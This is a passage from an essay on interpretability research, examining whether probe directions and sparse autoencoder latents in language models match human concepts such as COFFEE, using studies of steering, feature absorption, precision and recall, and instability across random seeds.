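Lovering and Pavlick considered several explanations for the failure on causality. One was that each network represented "horizontal oval" as a separate concept, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the naming classifier used only the combined concept. The networks did recognise simple concepts in earlier layers than the classes built from them. But before the final layer, mistakes about simple concepts and mistakes about classes mostly occurred on different pictures, which suggests that the first didn't cause the second.

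The removal method may also have been at fault. The naming classifier was itself a linear probe, so the test in effect checked whether one probe relied on the direction another had found. Many directions can predict the same property, so the classifier could have relied on a different one.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can choose a useless direction. They consider probes that predict a quantity, and calculate the weight that such a probe gives to each principal direction of the activity (principal directions are at right angles, and activity along one is uncorrelated with activity along the others). The weight is

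*w* = *cov* / (σ² + λ/*n*).

Here *cov* is the covariance between the activity along that direction and the quantity, σ² is the variance of that activity, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, while another has a covariance of 0.00001 and a variance of 0.000001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the direction along which activity barely varies gets the larger weight. If λ/*n* is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.00001.

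Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using people born between 1900 and 1999. They took the model's activity for one person's name, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the value from another person's name, and let the model complete "was born in 19". If the direction mattered, the predicted decade should have moved towards the other person's. The table compares two probes with a direction the researchers had trained specifically to shift the predicted decade in this way.

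| Direction | Error after the replacement | Angle to the direction trained for effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with a penalty | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained for effect | 6.4 | 0° |

The researchers would have got the same error of 13.7 by doing nothing. The probe without a penalty was the most accurate at reading birth years from the examples it had learned from, but its direction was useless for changing those birth years. Testing the probes on new people exposed the problem in Llama, but not in a small network they also studied. In the small network, the probe without a penalty was still about ten times as accurate as the other probe on new data, even though its direction had virtually no effect.

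So when an intervention has no effect, researchers may have removed or changed the wrong direction. This weakens the case against the networks that Lovering and Pavlick tested, but it doesn't show that those networks would pass a better test. Even the best direction in Llama only halved the error. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by trying interventions, so the probe's accuracy alone wouldn't have led them to it.

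An effect on the output doesn't establish the right functional role either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged factual statements under instructions to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activity into latents, then ranked the latents twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

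Switching off latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many such latents there were. Switching off latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and switching off random ones changed 1%. So the probe's direction included some activity that mattered to the answers and much that mattered less.

But when Tiwari and colleagues switched off 16 of the shared latents, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model didn't become more accurate. The latents clearly help the model answer "True", but they may not play the role of the concept TRUE, which should also help a thinker distinguish true statements from false ones.

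### Proxies for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) calls something in a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but fails to in at least one task outside the set. Boge thinks networks develop such proxies by themselves, but doubts that networks have concepts.

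Boge's standard for concepts is fairly modest. Concepts are stable but revisable representations that help explain what a thinker can do, and each belongs to at least a small web of other meaningful representations. Even Alex, a parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied, might meet this standard. He answered questions about whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape, which suggests that he represented colours and shapes separately and could combine them.

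Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues found units in it that matched trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the network drew. The units therefore played part of the role that the concept TREE plays when a person draws. But other units in such networks produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, for example in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that no person would learn to connect BED with greyish-violet smudges. A network that makes such connections has probably learned which patterns of pixels occur together rather than what a bed is.

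This argument isn't conclusive. People can have odd beliefs about beds and still have the concept BED, and the smudges may be failures of drawing, much as someone who knows what a horse looks like may draw one badly. Boge's definition of a proxy also fits some human concepts. The patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh can think about his ankles much as his doctor does, but he draws different conclusions about his thigh. If that were enough to make his concept a proxy, most of us would have only proxies for experts' concepts.

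Boge's argument therefore also depends on the claim that networks lack meaning and the right connections between representations. One reason he gives is that people can keep enriching a concept. A biology student may start with little more than the word "epigenetics" and gradually connect it with other things she knows, whereas training a network usually means minimising one fixed measure of error. This contrast is harder to apply to a chatbot that can use a definition it has just read, though that ability may not amount to revising a concept. Boge expected systems with several kinds of input to make it easier to argue that networks have concepts.

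Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is more willing to say that networks have concepts. He treats having a concept as a matter of abilities and doesn't require mental states or consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Networks are trained on labelled examples from a concept's extension, but Räz thinks they also learn some of its meaning. In one study, a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars developed units that responded to aeroplanes, though aeroplanes weren't among its labelled classes. It had apparently learned that aeroplanes are relevant to both kinds of scene.

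Räz's evidence comes from Bau's method of matching units with regions of pictures, so Freiesleben's doubts about the low scores apply to it. If the network has learned only some of the inferences that belong to AEROPLANE, the evidence supports the claim that the network's concept resembles the human one, but not that the two are identical.

Räz also accepts that researchers can easily misidentify what a network has learned. A method that chooses the best match from a fixed list of concepts will miss any concept that isn't on the list. Having people inspect the pictures doesn't remove the problem, because any limited set of examples fits more than one concept. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may represent a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

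Räz recommends checking each result with several methods that work in different ways, and using artificial data sets in which researchers label the simpler concepts as well as the classes, as Lovering and Pavlick did. But different methods can give the same wrong result if they rely on the same pictures, as in Freiesleben's example, where basketballs are the only orange objects. Interventions don't remove this problem. If all the aeroplanes in a collection are shiny tubes and nothing else is, removing a probe's direction might make the network worse at recognising hangars, whether the network had been detecting aeroplanes or shiny tubes.

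## How well a single sparse feature fits a single concept

A sparse autoencoder learns its latents without labels, so if a latent fits a human concept, the fit doesn't come from someone's choice of examples, as it may with a probe. But the training imposes its own requirements, and these affect which concepts the latents can fit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single units are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

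To see how superposition could produce such mixtures, suppose a network with two units has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, and later layers can read each feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along its direction. Suppose every feature that is present has a strength of 1. If only one is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero gives the right answer. If two are present, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so features interfere much less.

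A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its first part, the encoder, calculates the activity *f*ᵢ of each latent from the network's activation vector *x*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

This is like a linear probe, with weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, except that negative scores become zero. The second part, the decoder, gives each latent a direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the directions in proportion to the latents' activity to rebuild the vector:

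*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Here *c* is a constant vector and *m* is the number of latents. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + … + *f*ₘ|*d*ₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active at once. The factor |*d*ᵢ| is the length of the latent's direction. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making the activity tiny and the directions very long. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs, called Top-K, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* highest scores.

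This loss has no term for concepts, or even for what the network later does with its activity. Researchers hope that the reconstruction of the vectors with the lowest loss will also be one that people can understand. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability.

### How latents get their labels

An autoencoder can have millions of latents, so language models usually write the labels. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude pieces of text on which a latent was active and asked for an explanation. They then gave Claude the explanation and some new text and had it predict the latent's activity on each token (a word or part of a word). Each latent's score was the correlation between 540 of these predictions and its actual activity. Latents scored much better than single units.

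This procedure only concerns the inputs that activate a latent, so Bricken and colleagues also had Claude use the explanations to predict which tokens each latent would make the model more likely to output next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for single units, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A label can score well and still be wrong. The layer 29 latent that Ronge and colleagues found had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". If a collection of text contained "coffee" 50 times for every "coffin", about 98% of the latent's activity would be on "coffee". The label would predict that activity almost perfectly, and only someone who thought to test "coffin" would notice the error.

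Another latent's label mentioned the word "Morocco", but the latent was active on the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A third latent had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Suppressing it made the model avoid the word "exposure" there too.

In these cases, the latent may be perfectly regular and its label wrong. "The letters *coff*" would have described the layer 29 latent better, but with that label nobody would have thought the latent represented the concept COFFEE.

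### Anthropic's results of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 units, and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. They examined a few latents in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. When the researchers fixed the latent at its highest observed activity and gave the model a list of numbers to continue, the model produced text consistent with their interpretation.

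The latent also missed some Arabic. In the examples examined, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), and another latent was active in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the first latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic script.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in each language they tried. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

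Another latent seemed to represent errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Strengthening it made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Its activity on these errors is better evidence of a match than activity on the bridge's name in several languages, because the errors have little in common except being errors.

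Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had picked latents that were easy to analyse, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that their examples were not representative. Templeton and colleagues also thought they had probably found only a small fraction of the model's features. For instance, Claude could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a network is really made of features or features are just a convenient way to describe it.

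### Precision and recall

"Active on coffee" can mean that a latent is active mostly on coffee, or that it is active on most coffee. Researchers use two measures to keep these apart. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define them for a set *A* of examples to which the concept applies and a set *F* of examples on which the latent is active:

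precision = (number of examples in both *A* and *F*) / (number in *F*)

recall = (number of examples in both *A* and *F*) / (number in *A*).

Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances that activate the latent. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three equal 1 when the latent matches the concept exactly.

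Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens about coffee, and a latent is active on 900 of them and on 300 other tokens. Its precision is 900/1,200 = 0.75 and its recall is 900/1,000 = 0.9. If we ignored weak activity by raising the threshold for counting the latent as active, it might count as active on only 500 coffee tokens and 26 others. Its precision would then rise to 500/526 ≈ 0.95, and its recall would fall to 500/1,000 = 0.5.

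| Threshold | Coffee tokens | Other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 900 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Higher | 500 | 26 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

No threshold makes this latent match the concept exactly. Excluding the last 26 false alarms would require a higher threshold, and the current one already misses half the coffee tokens. The latent is completely inactive on 100 coffee tokens, so including them would mean counting it as active on every token in the text. In general, a threshold can give an exact match only if the latent is more active on every instance of the concept than on anything else.

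Researchers have studied precision more than recall because precision is easier to check. They normally look at a list of texts on which a latent was active, which shows false alarms but not misses. Templeton and colleagues said they had difficulty measuring how reliably a latent responds to its concept, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of texts about, say, brain science.

### What weak activity implies

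Real latents behave much like the invented one. Only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script when the Arabic latent was barely active, compared with 98% when it was strongly active. The bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and on San Francisco landmarks.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. The strength of the activity may represent the model's confidence that the concept applies, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two features, or features with overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong.

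These explanations have different consequences for the comparison with human concepts. If weak activity means low confidence, it isn't a false alarm, because a person may also briefly wonder whether a red bridge in a photograph is the Golden Gate. If it reflects how typical an example is, it could help make the latent similar to a human concept, at least in a prototype theory. But if the autoencoder has found a slightly wrong direction, as Bricken and colleagues thought possible, then the autoencoder causes the false alarms, and the network's own feature may fit the concept better than the latent does.

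Researchers often ignore weak activity, arguing that strong activity affects the output most. This is reasonable for predicting what the model will do, but harder to justify for determining whether the latent is the same as a human concept, because the higher threshold in the table also removed 400 correct responses.

### Five latents for coffee

In layer 18 of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found five latents with labels about coffee. One was the latent from the favourite-drink test, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The other four labels were about wine and coffee, coffee-related experiences, cafés and coffee culture, and the cultural significance of coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for cafés, and recorded the activity of all five latents on all the terms. If the labels were accurate, each latent should have been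 most active on the terms chosen for its label.

The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms, after the researchers rescaled the activations to make them comparable. On the terms chosen for cultural significance, the general coffee latent was nearly four times as active as the latent labeled for cultural significance. The latent for wine and coffee was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison".

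The similarity account can accommodate five latents with overlapping activity. Each may be similar to COFFEE in some respects, and the general latent is probably the most similar. Someone who claims that a latent is identical to the concept has to say which of the five is identical to it, and why the other four aren't.

Other latents had implausible labels. One labeled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. But Ronge and colleagues also found latents for abstract concepts that behaved as labeled. A latent for regret and mourning was active on words for sadness, and strengthening it turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sorrowful one. They were looking for problems and didn't draw a representative sample, so we can't tell from their examples how common either kind is.

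### Fragile steering

To steer Claude, Templeton and colleagues split an activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it left. They then fixed one latent at a chosen value, recomputed the reconstruction, and added the error back. Ronge and colleagues set the strength of the change with a coefficient, and a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The results sometimes depended on the steering coefficient in odd ways. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1, the completion was soccer, followed by a mention of basketball, and it changed to tennis only at 2. A latent for the effects of coffee on health changed the favourite drink to coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 the first drink named was a cup of hot tea. By 8, the output was also becoming less grammatical.

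If the tennis latent played the role of TENNIS, we would expect a small push to make tennis a little more likely, not to make the model switch to soccer. Perhaps it did make tennis more likely, but made soccer even more likely because the two sports share features. We can't tell from the outputs alone, because they show only which words the model chose, not how likely the alternatives were.

Steering also puts a network into states it may never reach by itself. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while ordinary text activates several related latents together. So a strange response to steering is weak evidence about a latent's normal role, and an impressive one, such as Claude describing itself as a bridge, is weaker evidence than it seems.

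### Feature absorption

Latents can also miss clear cases for reasons unrelated to the network. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letters of words, because nobody disputes whether a word starts with S. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word.

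A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the feature for S. Part of its direction pointed the same way as the direction a probe had found for "starts with S". This part was only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so the part contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed it, suppressing the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

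The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present with a strength of 1 whenever the word "short" occurs. An autoencoder could use one latent for each, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. It could also use a single latent for their sum, which has a length of √2, so the penalty would be about 1.41λ and the reconstruction just as good. Training therefore favours using the combined latent on "short" and leaving the S latent inactive there.

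Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with S, the latent for the more general feature became inactive exactly when both were present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested for it, though the amount varied. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes how a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of the tokens that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Often the latent is weakly active rather than inactive, and the absorbing latents supply the rest of the signal. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and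 those with many active latents the reverse.

Absorption matters for ordinary concepts because many of them are nested, as when every poodle is also a dog. If an autoencoder has a latent for poodles, training encourages its dog latent to stay inactive on poodles, even if the network itself represents poodles as dogs. The coffee latent's failure to respond to "ristretto", a type of coffee, could have a similar cause, though Ronge and colleagues didn't test for it. Such a miss would count against identifying the latent with COFFEE, but it wouldn't show that the network lacks the concept.

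### Latents compared with ordinary probes

If latents correspond closely to the concepts a network uses, they should help researchers detect those concepts, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. For each question, they trained a probe on up to 128 latents, chosen because their average activity differed most between the two answers, and compared it with probes trained directly on the activation vectors of Gemma-2-9B.

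Probes trained on latents were tested under ordinary conditions, with very few examples, with unequal numbers of yes and no answers, with wrong labels, and with test data that differed from the training data. On average, the latents gave no advantage in any of these settings. In a direct comparison, the probes trained on latents did better on only 2.2% of the questions.

One failure was a latent for the phrase "living room", which scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. The score is the chance that a random positive example activates the latent more than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A person who speaks both languages usually uses the same concept for a living room and a *salon*. The Golden Gate Bridge and coffee latents worked in several languages, so some latents do go beyond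 particular words.

The comparison also produced a result in favour of latents. One latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, but its activity often didn't match the labels in a standard collection. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the original label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the new judgments considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Latents are learned without labels, so they have no direct way to pick up labelling errors as a probe can.

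A probe has an advantage in these tests because researchers train it to fit the same category they test it on. So the results show that latents aren't usually the best available approximation to a human category, but not that the probe's direction is closer to a concept the network uses, because a probe can be accurate even when its direction has no effect on the network's output.

Newer designs have helped a little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Makelov and colleagues had better results on a narrow task. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They knew what mattered in these sentences, so they could calculate a direction for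 each name in a given role by averaging the activation vectors of the sentences where it had that role and subtracting the overall average. With some newer autoencoders, trained only on sentences of this kind, they could change the names in the model's activity about as well as with these directions. This is encouraging, but few concepts have such a tidy set of examples.

### Detection, separation and approximation

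Precision and recall are measured on a particular set of examples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats concepts as sets of inputs and defines three grades of fit that also account for where the examples come from. It applies these grades to single latents and to groups of latents, counting a group as active only if all its members are.

| Grade | Requirement |
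|---|---|
| Detection | The group is active on every instance of the concept, and perhaps on other things |
| Separation | Within the data, the group is active on every instance of the concept and on nothing else |
| Approximation | The region of activation space in which the group is active differs from the concept's region by at most a chosen amount, ε, even where there are no data |

Detection means perfect recall, which is easy to achieve because a latent that is active on everything detects every concept. Separation also requires perfect precision. Approximation, despite its name, is meant to be the strictest grade because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. If the data mention only coffee and tea, a latent could separate them by being active on everything on the coffee side of a boundary, and it might then also be active on vinegar when vinegar first comes up. Approximation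 therefore requires the agreement about new cases that Fodor and Lepore thought similarity couldn't guarantee.

How strict the test is depends on ε and on how much weight each part of the space gets. If regions without data get hardly any weight, a latent can be active throughout them and still pass.

The framework also explains why a single latent may be unable to separate a concept. With the encoder described above, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a tea token lies on a straight line between two coffee tokens, any latent active on both coffee tokens is also active on the tea token, so no group of such latents can exclude it. If the concept's instances form a compact cluster surrounded by other things, one boundary can't separate them, but several together can enclose them. In a test with artificial clusters, the F1 score for a surrounded cluster rose from 0.405 with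 one latent to 0.887 with seven. So the best match for a human concept in a network may be a combination of latents, none of which closely resembles the concept.

An experiment with Gemma-2-2B and 36 autoencoders also used first letters. For each letter, the researchers took the most selective latent among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The latent for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Many latents responded to tokens with the letter in second place and seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start".

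The latents also rarely matched the relations between concepts. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", so the latent for "tw" should be active on only some of the tokens that activate the latent for "t". Of 58,104 such pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had latents nested in this way. In 39% of the pairs, a single latent served for both concepts, and in 29%, neither latent's tokens included the other's. Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a specific latent taking over part of a general one, but the latents that took over the missed tokens were nearly always active on other tokens as well. One that took over many words starting with "st" was also active on "estanding". This suggests that the latents overlap in ways that don't follow the human hierarchy at all.

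Letters are a hard test in one respect, because models receive whole tokens and have to learn how those tokens are spelled. Latents for meanings might fit their concepts better. In 70% of the latent pairs whose broader member was still fairly specific, the two were related as a general term and a particular one, such as news media and Reuters.

### Vague edges

Human concepts have vague boundaries too, so it may seem unfair to demand an exact match. People hesitate and disagree over whether coffee liqueur or a roasted chicory drink counts as coffee. If there is no exact set of coffee tokens, a precision of 0.75 depends partly on which tokens someone decided to count.

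This objection gives some reason to doubt the numbers. Suppose people disagree about 200 of the 300 false alarms in the invented case, perhaps because the text mentions coffee cake or mocha ice cream. Leaving those out raises precision from 0.75 to 0.9. Researchers could do the same with real latents by having several people label each token and counting only the tokens they agree on.

But most of the failures described above involve clear cases. A coffin is plainly not a kind of coffee, "short" starts with S, and *salon* can mean a living room. Alcatraz is also plainly distinct from the Golden Gate Bridge, but people associate the two, so the latent's weak activity on San Francisco landmarks looks more like association than vagueness.

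Vagueness doesn't rule out an exact match either. Two vague concepts can be the same if they are vague in the same places and to the same degree. A latent's activity comes in degrees, so it could in principle be high where everyone says "coffee", lower where people are divided, and zero where nobody would say it. To test for this, researchers would have to drop the threshold and compare the latent's activity on each token with the proportion of people who apply the word. A latent that passed would fit the vague concept better than one with a sharp boundary, even if the sharp one had a very high F1 score.

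## Whether a network has one correct set of features

In one layer of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found five latents with coffee labels. A different autoencoder for the same layer might have had two such latents, or twenty. This suggests an argument against identifying any feature with a concept:

1. A feature can be identical with a concept only if there is a definite fact about which features the network has.
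2. Which features researchers find depends on their method, including how many latents they allow and the random numbers from which training starts.
3. Nothing in the network makes one method's results the correct ones.
4. Therefore, there is no definite fact about which features the network has, and no feature is identical with a concept. A label such as "coffee" describes one way of dividing up the network's activity.

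Many researchers would say that something in the network does favour one set of features over others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as carving networks "at their joints", but says that current methods of dividing them up lack solid theoretical foundations.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A network would have one correct set of features if the strong feature hypothesis were true. On this hypothesis, everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in its activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the network. A long enough list of labelled directions would then describe everything the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that many researchers hope to make such a list, perhaps to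 check that a model will never lie.

Probing and steering support the weaker hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions, but they don't show that networks represent everything this way.

There are two reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. First, it isn't clear what counts as a single meaning, since DOG could be one simple concept or a combination of breed concepts. Second, some variables may have no meaning outside the computation they belong to. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter does by looking only at the program's inputs. A network might contain variables like that.

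The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose a move by searching thousands of continuations, yet no part of the program represents why the move is better. Similarly, a network might respond correctly to inputs about coffee through many small learned tendencies, none of which is a coffee feature.

These objections don't rule out a fact about which features a network has. For example, a network could represent coffee by one definite direction and handle chess in some other way. To support the argument against identity, we need evidence about the features researchers actually find.

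### Larger dictionaries

An autoencoder's latents are together called its dictionary, and researchers choose the dictionary's size before training. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, a pattern called feature splitting. For example, one latent in a small dictionary was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

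Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives the correct features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature consists of simpler ones). They studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

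To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger one. An added latent contained new information if it helped the smaller autoencoder rebuild activation vectors, and mostly duplicated existing latents if it made the reconstruction worse. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it. The smaller autoencoder's average error was 3.29 when that latent was active and 2.70 otherwise, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger autoencoder. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

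Small dictionaries are incomplete, but larger ones may merge separate features into combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active on a blue square. Or it could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training rewards having few active latents, so a large dictionary may contain BLUE SQUARE instead of BLUE and SQUARE.

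Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a first one. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Another language model, given only the labels of the parts, picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time.

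This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the network's concept of Einstein has these parts. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in countless ways, and the human concept EINSTEIN doesn't include starting with E. The parts may be closer to a conception of Einstein. They also left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained, and the unexplained portion may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists.

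### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a number called the random seed. If its latents were the network's own features, they shouldn't depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same texts in the same order but different seeds. They then paired the latents one to one so that partners were as similar as possible on average, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

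Only 42% of the latents were shared between seeds. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had labels that predicted their activity well, such as one for articles and other common words in legal language. Someone who trained a single autoencoder could therefore find a convincing latent that another seed wouldn't have produced.

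Even the shared latents weren't necessarily the same. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it shows only that the directions are similar.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) later found more agreement, reporting in *Position* an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents in Pythia-160M. Latents that were active more often matched better, with similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. The researchers chose the settings that gave the most consistent results, and they used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

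In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

| Study | Network | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
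|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of latents found in both runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Share of latents found in both runs | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine between partners | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Share of latents found in nearly all runs | 52% |

The unstable latents mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents worsened the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a number they chose because unstable latents are active less often. Automatic labels mentioned fragments of words more often for unstable latents and phrases more often for stable ones.

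The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they weren't just noise either. In the same way, two surveyors can describe positions in the same field using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

### Why runs disagree

Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a network has no correct set of features, because the autoencoders may have failed to find it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. When there were 12,288 true features, Top-K autoencoders, a standard method, learned directions whose average cosine with the true ones was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match.

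Under some conditions, the data do determine the features. Song and colleagues use a theorem about vectors that are each a sum of at most *k* directions from a dictionary. If no two different combinations of up to *k* directions give the same vector, then enough suitable examples determine every direction, apart from its length and sign and the order of the list. With *d* directions, the theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

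*n* = *k* × (number of ways to choose *k* directions from *d*)²

examples. For 16 directions with three active at a time, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice. But the theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve, and a dictionary of the right size, which nobody knows for a real network. In another artificial test, autoencoders with 160 latents recovered 80 true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed less with each other (0.77) because they used their spare latents differently.

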